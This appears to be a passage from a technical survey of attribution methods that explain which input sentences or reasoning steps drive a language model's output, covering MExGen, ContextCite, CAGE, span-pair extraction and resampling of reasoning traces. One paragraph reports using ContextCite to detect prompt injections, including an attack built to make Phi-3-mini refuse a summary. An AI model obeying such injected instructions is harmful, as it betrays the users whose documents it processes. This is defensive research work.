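normalized score = (score − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible)

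If the worst possible score is 0 for both models, the normalized scores are 0.93 and 0.40. Edin and colleagues found that this normalization can overturn conclusions about which models have more faithful explanations. It doesn't change how the methods rank for a single model and input. However, finding the best and worst deletion orders exactly is feasible only for short inputs.

### MExGen

A summarizer is harder to explain than a classifier because it outputs only text, not a numerical score, and its input may be a whole article. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a framework called MExGen.

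MExGen uses a "scalarizer" to convert the output into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, this number is the length-normalized log-probability of the original output given an altered input.

Many commercial models return only text, so the model generates a new output from the altered input, and a smaller model measures how similar the new output is to the original one. In one example, the question is where Beyoncé was born, and the original answer is "She was born and raised in Houston". Deleting "and raised" from the source text changes the answer to "She was born in Houston", with a similarity of 0.4. Deleting the whole phrase about Houston changes it to "Not in the context", with a similarity of 0.01.

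The choice of scalarizer affects how the parts of the input are ranked. On news summaries, the rankings from five text-only scalarizers correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with the ranking from log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities where possible. Their results favor BERTScore as a substitute. BERTScore matches the token embeddings of the two texts.

Scoring then goes from coarse units to fine ones:

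1. Split the input into sentences (or paragraphs, if it is very long) and score each one.
2. Select the few highest-scoring sentences, optionally requiring a minimum score.
3. Split those sentences into phrases or words, and leave the others whole.
4. Score the mixed set of units again.

Any of three algorithms can compute the scores. The simplest is leave-one-out. C-LIME deletes random combinations of at most two or three units and fits a linear model to the results, using about 5 or 10 deletions per unit. LIME, the older method it adapts, uses thousands in total by default, regardless of the text's length. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by considering only combinations of neighboring units. For all three algorithms, the number of model calls grows linearly with the number of units.

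For an article of 40 sentences with 25 words each, leave-one-out on every word would need 1,000 altered inputs. Scoring the sentences first would need 40. If MExGen then splits the top three sentences into five phrases each, scoring the resulting 37 sentences and 15 phrases would need another 52, for a total of 92. C-LIME with 10 deletions per unit would need 920, nearly as many as leave-one-out on single words.

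Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on two news summarization datasets, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Their main baseline, PartitionSHAP, gives one score to each span of tokens. They allowed it at least as many model calls as MExGen. The table shows the area under the curve of score drop against tokens deleted, up to 20% of the tokens, so higher is better.

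| Task | Model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
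| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

MExGen did better in seven of the eight rows. The areas are not normalized, so the higher numbers on SQuAD don't mean that explanations of answers are more faithful than explanations of summaries.

Leave-one-out comes close to the more elaborate algorithms throughout, which suggests that interactions are modest on these tasks. But for Flan-UL2 and Llama-3, all three variants used leave-one-out to pick the sentences to split, which makes their results somewhat similar by design. The comparison is fairer for DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, where the best variant beat leave-one-out by 4% to 11%. News articles and encyclopedia paragraphs seldom repeat information, so the gap could be wider for a prompt full of overlapping search results.

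Asking the model which parts of the article mattered was a weaker method. Monteiro Paes and colleagues numbered the sentences and phrases and asked two models to rank them by how important they were to the models' own summaries. For Granite-3.3-8B, with log-probabilities as the measure, MExGen scored about 19 on XSUM and about 17 on CNN/Daily Mail, while the model's own ranking scored 9.5 and 7.1. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 did better. On CNN/Daily Mail, its own ranking scored 13.5, the same as leave-one-out and just below C-LIME's 14.1.

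### ContextCite

MExGen starts from the full text and removes a little at a time. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead removes about half of the sentences at random, then works out which ones mattered. It aims to find the sentences that led the model to a statement, which it distinguishes from sentences that support the statement. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence led to the statement even though no sentence supports it.

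For a context of d sentences, ContextCite works as follows:

1. Keep each sentence with probability ½ and delete the rest.
2. Calculate the probability p of the original answer given what remains.
3. Convert p to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Repeat with new random deletions, usually 32 to 256 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences were present.

The weights of the linear model are the scores. If zᵢⱼ is 1 when sentence j was present in run i and 0 otherwise, and gᵢ is the logit from that run, the fit chooses an intercept b and weights w₁ … w_d that minimize the squared error plus a penalty:

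Σᵢ (gᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Software packages scale the first term differently. The logit is a better target than the probability because a linear model can predict any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. For a long answer, whose probability is tiny, the logit nearly equals the log-probability.

The penalty, known as LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero, which suits this problem because few sentences usually matter. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time, only a handful typically changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more, even in long contexts. The fit can therefore succeed with fewer runs than there are sentences, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also points out. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k log d, where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total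 number of sentences. Doubling the length of a document adds few runs if k stays the same, but doubles the number needed for MExGen's sentence-level pass.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite found two sentences that accounted for most of the answer. The logits from other random deletions fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present. Deleting both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of deleting each alone, so the linear model was a good description in this case.

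Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (questions that require several documents) and CNN/Daily Mail. Their first test deletes the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measures the drop in log-probability. The second, the linear datamodeling score, deletes random sets of sentences and computes the rank correlation between the summed scores of the remaining sentences and the resulting probabilities. Because it uses only ranks, it doesn't depend on how far a model's probability can fall.

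With 32 runs of the model, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. By definition, no method can beat leave-one-out when the test deletes one sentence, but leave-one-out needs a run for every sentence. The TyDi QA articles averaged 166 sentences, and the longest had 872. ContextCite needs the same 32 runs for an article of any length, and those runs can explain every statement in an answer.

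The scores also helped find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, although some of the test sets had only about 20 examples. In one of the failures, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York, that contained an attack designed to make it refuse, but the top-scoring sentence was about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused to summarize the article even without the attack, so that sentence was probably the real cause.

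### Influence that passes through earlier output

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a case in which ContextCite can miss the source of a statement. A model is given a text that includes someone's birth year, 1990, and generates, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." To explain the second sentence, ContextCite keeps the first one in the model's input. Deleting the birth year from the source then changes little, because the year is still in the first generated sentence.

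Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a way to trace such indirect influence, called CAGE. For each sentence the model wrote, CAGE scores all the text before it, including the model's earlier sentences. Any existing attribution method can provide these scores. CAGE then changes negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that the shares for each written sentence add up to 1. Finally, it passes the credit for the model's own sentences back to the prompt:

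total influence of p on g = direct share of p in g + Σ (direct share of h in g) × (total influence of p on h)

Here p is a prompt sentence, g is the sentence to explain, and the sum covers every sentence h that the model wrote before g.

Suppose the prompt gives the birth year in one sentence and the current year in another, and the model writes "He was born in 1990" and then "He is 34 years old". The direct shares for the model's first sentence are 0.9 for the birth year and 0.1 for the current year. For its second sentence, they are 0.1 for the birth year, 0.3 for the current year and 0.6 for the model's first sentence. The total influence of the birth year on the age is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and that of the current year is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. Without the indirect part, the current year would seem three times as important as the birth year. In the terms of Nguyen's contract,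 only the prompt is eligible for credit, but the model's earlier output is not held fixed.

Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five attribution methods and tested it on two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The tasks were repeating facts from a list, solving arithmetic word problems, and answering multi-step questions. CAGE improved every result on deletion tests, by 11% on average for facts and multi-step questions and by 16% for arithmetic.

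The paper's headline figure, an average gain of up to 40%, comes from another measure, coverage of the correct sentences. Walker and Ewetz inserted "Unrelated sentence." among the sentences of each arithmetic problem, then counted how many original sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. With simple sentence deletion on Llama 3 3B, coverage rose from 0.24 to 0.42. This measure assumes that the model used every original sentence about equally, so it tests whether the explanation matches a sensible solution more than whether it matches the model's computation. The deletion results are better evidence of faithfulness. Walker and Ewetz didn't compare CAGE with ContextCite or MExGen.

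CAGE's shares can't be negative and always add up to 1. As a result, the prompt gets full credit even for an answer that the model learned in training, and a sentence that made the answer less likely gets a share of zero, as an irrelevant sentence would. Walker and Ewetz report that the results got substantially worse when they relaxed either rule, since negative influences can cancel out or grow out of control as they pass through the graph.

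HETA, by Pramanik and colleagues (2026), is a token-level method that combines the flow of influence through the model's layers, the change in the predictions when a token is masked, and second derivatives. Second derivatives can detect redundancy that the plain gradient misses. In the earlier example where either of two sentences suffices, the second derivative with respect to both is −0.8.

### Damaged text

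Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the ones that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. The deleted sentence's score then includes the effect of a false statement that was not in the original.

More natural replacements have not clearly helped. Monteiro Paes and colleagues masked words and had BERT fill the gaps, but found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with a base method that replaced sentences with text predicted by a language model, and with another that used end-of-text markers. The two did about equally well (0.218 and 0.221 on arithmetic with Llama 3 8B, where lower is better). But the test also replaced sentences with end-of-text markers,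 so it can't show which replacement better approximates the prompt without the sentences' information.

Researchers also disagree about how much text to delete. Monteiro Paes and colleagues delete at most two or three units at once in C-LIME, because explanations tend to be more accurate when the altered inputs stay close to the original. C-LIME did clearly better than ordinary LIME when both used the same units and number of model calls. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete half of the context, which they found worked better than SHAP's sampling weights.

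MExGen and ContextCite each did well on a test that resembles the method. The MExGen curves stop after 20% of the tokens, which favors small deletions. PartitionSHAP, which deletes larger sets, overtook MExGen toward the end of some curves. The linear datamodeling score uses random deletions like those that ContextCite learns from. Scores that come from deletion have an advantage over attention weights or a model's own ranking when the test also deletes text. Neither paper compares the two methods directly. Small deletions may be better for measuring the effect of one sentence, and large ones for predicting what happens when much of the context is gone.

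### Redundant sentences and answers from memory

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their linear model will fail when many sentences contain the same information, because the answer changes only when all of them are removed. In the two-sentence table, ContextCite without the penalty would give each sentence a weight of 2.2 in all three columns. Like Shapley values, its scores therefore can't distinguish duplicates from sentences that the model needs together. The linear model is exact when each sentence adds half, but it misses every logit by 1.1 in the other two columns. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few random deletions to check the predictions before trusting the scores. Here, that check would show that the sentences interact, but not whether they are duplicates or are needed together.

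A fact that a model learned in training has the same effect as a duplicate sentence, except that the experimenter can't remove it. If the model learned that Paris is the capital of France, removing the sentence that states this barely changes the answer, so the sentence gets a low score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this unintuitive but correct, because the model didn't depend on the sentence. Running the model with no context shows whether it could have answered from training alone, but not which source it used when both were available.

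The usual tests detect this poorly because they mostly measure whether a method ranks sentences correctly. Suppose deleting the context lowers an answer's probability only from 0.95 to 0.94. A method can still rank the sentences perfectly by their shares of that 0.01, and a display that highlights the top three will look the same as one for an answer that came entirely from the context.

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) built cases in which they could establish whether the model had used the context, then checked whether the highlights reflected this. Highlights that scored high on faithfulness could still be poor indicators of context use. Every method they tried had trouble with longer contexts, and the position of the relevant text affected the scores. A user who wants to know whether an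 answer came from the supplied documents therefore needs the size of the total effect as well as the highlights.

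## Experiments on relations between passages

Some labels describe how two texts relate, so neither text alone can explain them. For example, "Blood pressure showed no difference" is a refutation only when paired with a claim such as "green tea lowers blood pressure". Deleting either text would make the label REFUTES unlikely, as in the "both needed" column of the two-sentence table.

Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, worked out which relations justify each label in fact-checking and in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). A contradiction needs at least one pair of opposed phrases, such as "two women" and "two men". For an entailment, everything in the hypothesis must match the premise or be more general, as "dinner" is more general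 than "French dinner". A neutral hypothesis is more specific than the premise in at least one place, or adds something the premise doesn't mention.

Three annotators marked such pairs in 7,071 examples from two datasets, SNLI (inferences about image captions) and FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia). Ray Choudhury and colleagues then deleted the marked phrases from the inputs of six BERT-family classifiers. As a control, they deleted the marked phrase on one side and a random phrase on the other. On SNLI contradictions, deleting opposed phrases lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.088 per deleted token, against 0.049 for the control. Neutral examples showed a similar gap (0.060 against 0.036), but the control deletions lowered the probability more on SNLI entailments and in most of the FEVER comparisons. There is decent evidence that these classifiers use opposed phrases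 to detect contradictions in short captions, but much less that they do so in longer passages.

### From words to pairs of spans

Earlier methods enlarged the unit of explanation within a single text. *SelfExplain* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) introduced a classifier that scores the phrases in its input and retrieves the most influential phrases from its training data. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demirtürk and colleagues, 2022) adapted SHAP to score grammatical constituents, the nested phrases that a parser finds in a sentence. For example, it scores both "in those who drank green tea" and the smaller constituent inside it, "green tea". *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady) used grammatical dependencies to compute Shapley values for text generation.

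A constituent is easier to read than a list of tokens, but it belongs to only one sentence. Explaining a contradiction between two texts requires a unit that links part of one text to part of the other.

### How span-pair extraction works

Ray Choudhury and colleagues get such units from attention. Each layer of a transformer (the kind of network behind BERT and current language models) updates every token's internal vector using an average of information from other tokens, weighted by attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute these averages in parallel with different weights.

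The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the head in the final layer that matters most to the answer. One version cuts the classifier's final vector c into one block per head and picks the block with the largest Σ sign(cᵢ)wᵢ, where w holds the classifier's weights for the predicted label. Another trains a small classifier with one adjustable weight per head and picks the head with the largest weight.
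2. Keep only the attention weights between tokens in different texts.
3. Build a graph in which tokens are nodes and attention weights are the strengths of the links.
4. Find communities, meaning groups of tokens with strong links inside the group and weak links to the rest, using the Louvain algorithm.
5. Within each community, join neighboring tokens from the same text into spans, and pair the spans from one text with those from the other.
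6. Score each pair by adding up the links between its two spans.

The original graph is directed, with separate links for the attention from token p to token q and from q to p. In their work on uncertainty in fact-checking, which builds on span pairs, Sun and colleagues symmetrize the weights before building the graph:

a′(p, q) = ½ (A(p, q) + A(q, p))

If "fell" gives "difference" a weight of 0.2 and "difference" gives "fell" 0.4, the link has a strength of 0.3. In a model that reads only from left to right, earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, so one of the two weights is always zero and averaging them just halves the other.

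Ray Choudhury and colleagues linked each claim to a single piece of evidence and left out FEVER examples that needed more. Sun and colleagues ran the extraction three times: once for the claim and the first passage, once for the claim and the second passage, and once for the two passages together. The invented weights below are for the two green tea passages, with three tokens from each.

| Passage 1 | "no" | "difference" | "300" |
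|---|---|---|---|
| "pressure" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| "fell" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| "120" | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The Louvain algorithm looks for the grouping with the highest modularity, which compares the links inside each community with what one would expect if the same tokens linked up at random. For symmetrized weights, it is

Q = Σ [L/m − (D/2m)²], summed over the communities

where L is the total strength of the links inside a community, D is the sum of its tokens' link strengths, and m is the total for the whole graph, which is 1 here. The algorithm starts with every token on its own. It joins "pressure" to "difference", "fell" to "no" and "120" to "300", because each of these moves raises Q the most. It then merges the first two groups, which raises Q from 0.116 to 0.155. Merging everything into one community would lower Q to 0, so it stops.

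"Pressure" and "fell" are adjacent in passage 1, and "no" and "difference" are adjacent in passage 2, so the top pair is "pressure fell" and "no difference", with a score of 0.80. The next is "120" and "300", with 0.10. Adding up links favors long spans, so some later versions divide by the number of tokens in the pair, which gives these pairs scores of 0.20 and 0.05.

The score doesn't show whether the two spans agree or conflict. Sun and colleagues have a language model label each pair afterward, so the labels are based on the text and not on the original model's attention.

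Real output is less clear. For a premise about "one tan girl" and a hypothesis about "a boy", the top pair was those two phrases. For a premise about a family enjoying the ocean waves and a hypothesis about a family at a restaurant, the top pair was "feeling" and "is". Keeping only the top three pairs preserved the classifiers' accuracy much better than keeping random phrases. But random phrases did much better on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the predicted probability drops when the phrases are deleted. Ray Choudhury and colleagues call the success modest, which seems fair.

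### Tokens, token pairs and span pairs compared

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared explanations that list single tokens with explanations that list token pairs or span pairs. They used BERT and BART classifiers on SNLI and FEVER, and computed each type of explanation from Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients, which makes 12 comparisons. Three span pairs contain many more words than three tokens, so they gave every type the same number of distinct tokens.

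To measure faithfulness, they counted how often the predicted label changed when they masked the highlighted tokens (comprehensiveness) or masked everything else (sufficiency). Single tokens were the most comprehensive in 7 of the 12 comparisons, token pairs in 5 and span pairs in none, although span pairs were always more comprehensive than a random choice. On sufficiency, span pairs came first in 7 comparisons and single tokens in 3, but on FEVER both kinds of pairs did little better than a random choice, if at all.

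Span pairs did better on agreement with human annotations. The table gives the mean average precision for whole pairs, in percent, which is high when the pairs that people marked rank near the top. All its explanations come from attention.

| | Span pairs | Random span pairs | Token pairs | Random token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | 57.4 | 33.8 | 37.0 | 23.4 |
| SNLI, BART | 47.3 | 28.3 | 35.2 | 13.8 |
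| FEVER, BERT | 28.1 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| FEVER, BART | 20.7 | 16.8 | 2.6 | 8.6 |

Span pairs beat token pairs in every row, but random span pairs also beat random token pairs, by 8 to 14 points. Some of the advantage therefore comes from using spans instead of tokens, regardless of what the model does. With Shapley values for BERT on SNLI, span pairs scored 30.2, below the 33.8 for random span pairs.

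The third property was simulatability, meaning how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's output. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein had a second model make these predictions in place of a person. Span pairs helped the second model most in at least 9 of the 12 comparisons and raised its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) by up to 7.9 points. With BERT, span pairs came first in 5 of 6 comparisons when symbols marked them inside the text, but in only 2 of 6 when they were listed after the text.

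The last property, complexity, is the entropy of the importance scores, which is low when a few units score much higher than the rest. Span pairs and single tokens had about the same complexity, and token pairs were usually worse.

### The trade-off for span pairs

Span pairs thus agreed best with people and did worst on comprehensiveness. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein attribute this to the extra words that make a phrase coherent. With a budget of four tokens, the green tea span pair covers "pressure", "fell", "no" and "difference". A token method could skip "pressure", which has little effect on the verdict, and mask "lowers" in the claim instead. A reader would find the phrases clearer, but masking the four separate words would probably change more verdicts.

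They suggest that the Louvain algorithm may also be responsible for the trade-off, in which case a better extraction method could remove it. The human annotations make this explanation less convincing, because no algorithm chose those spans. On SNLI contradictions, the shortest opposed spans, usually single words, lowered the probability by 0.215 per token, compared with 0.088 for full phrases. Using phrases at all seems to reduce comprehensiveness somewhat.

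A larger problem is that these masking tests don't take the pairing into account. They treat each explanation as a set of tokens, so pairing "pressure fell" with "300" and "120" with "no difference" would give the same result as the sensible pairing once all the tokens are masked. Only the agreement scores depend on which spans are paired, and they measure plausibility. To test whether two spans jointly affect the model's output, one could mask them and calculate their interaction, using entropy as the output for the green tea passages. Neither study reports such a test.

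### The dispute over attention

An attention weight measures how much one token draws on information from another, but that information may have no effect on the answer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reported that attention weights often correlated poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each prediction, although a model learns them together with the rest of its computation. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

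The objection is especially serious for span pairs. The classifiers that Ray Choudhury and colleagues used compute the label from the final vector of a single special token at the start of the input. Of the last layer's attention weights, only the special token's own affect that vector. The weight from "fell" to "difference" affects only the final vector of "fell", which the classifier doesn't use, so setting that weight to zero would not change the label. The same is true of a left-to-right model that computes its answer from the last token's final vector. At best, these weights indicate connections that the model made in earlier layers. The choice of head is also questionable. The layer mixes the heads' outputs before producing the final vector, so a block of that vector doesn't correspond to a single head.

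Attention did fairly well when Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein masked text. Attention and Shapley values beat Integrated Gradients on comprehensiveness overall, and attention was the best of the three for single tokens in BERT. But Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein scored each token by the attention between it and the special first token, which can affect the label, so this result gives little support to attention weights between passages.

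A better reply is that the method doesn't need attention, because any score for pairs of tokens can supply the links, as Ray Choudhury and colleagues point out. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, for example, tried Bivariate Shapley, which averages a token's contribution over only those orders in which the other token is already present. Applied to the two-sentence table, it would give the pair 0 if either sentence suffices, 0.4 if both are needed and 0.2 if each adds half. Unlike ordinary Shapley values, it can therefore distinguish the three cases, though a positive score doesn't prove an interaction.

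### Discourse structure

Linguists name more relations between statements than "agree" and "conflict". Rhetorical Structure Theory, for example, divides a text into elementary units and joins them into a tree. Each join has a named relation, such as cause or contrast, and often a central part (the nucleus) and a less essential one (the satellite). *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models* (2020) uses this theory to study neural language models.

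Very few studies explain model decisions in terms of relations between passages. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, found only one earlier study of how transformers encode discourse relations. They also cite two systems that build rhetorical structure into a network to make it more explainable, one for inference across languages and one for science questions.

In the earlier study, *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) gave GPT-2 medium the start of a statement, a connective and two possible endings. After "Bob is hungry, so", the right ending is "he goes to the canteen", and after "Bob is hungry, but", it is "the canteen is closed". They estimated which internal connections would switch the model's choice if they carried values from the "so" run into the "but" run. About 0.2% of the connections restored around 90% of the full model's preference for the original ending.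 A known circuit for a different task, working out which person a sentence refers to, leveled off at about 50%. Connections found using relations from one theory of discourse also worked for relations from two other theories. The model needed extra training for the task and was still right only about 80% of the time.

Bhattacharyya and Wein studied "so" and "yet" in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to fill in "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "She breaks rules, yet she was ___ to join the team." SHAP scores showed that "so" pushed Llama toward "able" after a positive verb, as in "studied hard, so", and toward "unable" after a negative one. Its effect depended on the verb, as one would expect if the model was using the relation between the clauses. Swapping the internal values at "so" or "yet" changed the answer only in early and middle layers. The test set had just 30 items,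 and the swaps covered only sentences that the model got right.

These experiments change the model's internal values and observe the result, so they avoid the objection to attention-based explanations. But they only explain how the model chooses between two endings when a connective such as "but" already marks the relation. Passages in fact-checking usually come from different documents with no connective between them, so the model has to infer the contrast.

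## Experiments that resample the model's own reasoning

Unlike the sentences of a prompt, the sentences of a reasoning trace are written by the model, which then uses each one as input for the next. Deleting a sentence from a finished trace therefore leaves in place any later text that the model wrote because of it. If a trace says "5 × 4 = 20" and later "so the answer is 20", deleting the calculation leaves the answer in place, although the model might never have reached 20 without it.

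Resampling avoids this problem. The experimenter cuts the trace at some point, discards the rest and has the model finish it many times. Each complete continuation is a rollout, and the share of rollouts that end in each answer estimates how likely that answer was at the cut. Repeating this with the cut one sentence later shows how much that sentence changed those probabilities. The model continues only from the text before the cut, and nothing else carries over from the original run, so any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the text.

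### Forking points

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) resamples at single tokens. Suppose a model has to name the current British head of state. If it writes in its reasoning that the year is 2021, it will answer Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, it will answer King Charles. The probability of the name is close to 1 by the time the model writes it, so the probabilities of the final tokens do not show the uncertainty about the year.

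They had GPT-3.5 write one answer to each question. At every position t they tried up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations for each. The distribution of final answers at that position is a weighted average:

o(t) = Σ P(w | text before t) × o(t, w), summed over the tokens w

Here o(t, w) is the distribution of final answers when the token at position t is w. A statistical model then searched for positions where o(t) changed abruptly.

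One question required identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when the model named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. A confidence estimate for Mia Sara would be about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last.

Bigelow and colleagues tested 30 questions per task and found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers when the task was to join the last letters of four names. The share was 43% on multiple-choice exam questions, roughly 30% on math problems and multi-step questions, and zero on a simple coin-flip puzzle. Some forks came at tokens with no obvious bearing on the answer. In one math problem, an opening parenthesis made $3,528 more likely, while a different token in the same place made $504 more likely. *Why Do Reasoning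 Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reported that starting a trace with "Let" instead of "To" can change its structure, length and accuracy.

If resampling a single token, such as a parenthesis, changes the answer, this shows that the outcome was unstable but doesn't explain why the model gave its answer. Whole sentences are easier to interpret than single tokens.

### Regenerating a trace from each sentence

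In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled a model's reasoning at individual sentences. They used the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B and 10 difficult math problems that it solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. For each problem, they took one trace with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

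An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model and force an answer. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times after each sentence by adding the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and compared the answers before and after the sentence. This test underrates plans, because a plan doesn't change the forced answers until the model carries it out. If the answer depends on a calculation near the end of the trace, forced answers will be wrong at every earlier point, and the sentence that led to the calculation will seem unimportant.

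Their alternative was to let the model finish its reasoning, with 100 rollouts from each sentence. They compared the distributions of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln[P(a) / Q(a)], summed over the answers a

The simplest comparison is between rollouts that keep sentence S and rollouts in which the model writes some other sentence T in its place. But T often says the same thing as S, which makes S look unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the rollouts in which T differs in meaning:

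importance(S) = D[ p(answer | T in place of S, T unlike S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

A separate model converts each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as dissimilar if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8, the median for such pairs in the study.

Suppose 90% of rollouts are correct after S and 50% are correct after a sentence with a different meaning, and there is only one wrong answer. The importance of S is then 0.51. If 60 of the 100 replacements rephrased S, 74% of the unfiltered rollouts would be correct, and the divergence would be only 0.10.

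In one trace, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, but the right answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three bits (110). The share of correct rollouts fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which proposed converting the number to decimal. Forced answers did not show this rise, because the model had not yet converted anything at sentence 13. One replacement sentence that also led to the right answer was "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", the kind of paraphrase that the filter is meant to remove.

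The same rollouts can link one sentence to another. The influence of S on a later sentence F is

P(F appears | S) − P(F appears | T in place of S, T unlike S)

where F "appears" if a rollout contains a sentence close to it in meaning. In a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the 4's in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. A later sentence that added up the 4's lowered the probability of one more check by 0.22.

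### Planning, backtracking and calculation

Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight types. With forced answers, calculations had the largest effect. With full rollouts, calculations and recalled facts mattered less than planning and "uncertainty management", which includes backtracking sentences such as "Wait, I made a mistake". The ranking was similar for a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same 10 problems.

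A calculation can get a low score even when the answer depends on it. Once the model has written "convert to decimal", it will nearly always do the multiplication, and a rollout that skips it at one point will probably do it a sentence later. The filter also leaves little data on calculations, because the model tends to replace them with similar ones. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning.

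Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object to both parts of the formula. KL divergence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model toward its final answer or away from it, and it also counts shifts among answers that nobody cares about. The filter makes estimates noisy when the model is nearly certain what to write. They use a simpler quantity from reinforcement learning, the advantage of a step:

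advantage = P(original final answer | text up to and including the step) − P(original final answer | text before the step)

Du and colleagues estimated this probability with 50 rollouts per step on 180 math questions. They used three sizes of Qwen3 with "thinking mode" off, and also ran the smallest with it on for a subset of the questions. With only 50 rollouts, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 10 percentage points if the true probability is 0.5 throughout, so a trace with a hundred steps will contain several large jumps by chance. They therefore looked for lasting shifts across many steps, and called a step consequential only if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 points.

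Few steps passed this test. For the smallest model with thinking mode off, fewer than 3% did. In that model's correct answers, uncertainty management and self-checks were most often consequential with thinking mode off, while uncertainty management and calculations were with it on. The high ranking of calculations is hard to attribute to the choice of measure, because a calculation that most rollouts would have repeated anyway has an advantage near zero. The finding that backtracking is important has held up reasonably well, but the claim that planning matters more than calculation rests on 10 problems and may depend on the model.

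A sentence's type is a poor guide to its importance. In one geometry trace, the model suggested that it had made an error in the problem setup, and the probability of its final answer did not change. When it later suggested that the error was in the coordinates of point A, the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%. Du and colleagues asked language models to find the consequential steps from the text alone. The best model scored about a ninth of what the noise in the rollouts would allow. They also trained models for the task. On traces with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of these models' most confident picks were right, compared with 8% to 16% on traces with correct answers.

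### Attention from later sentences

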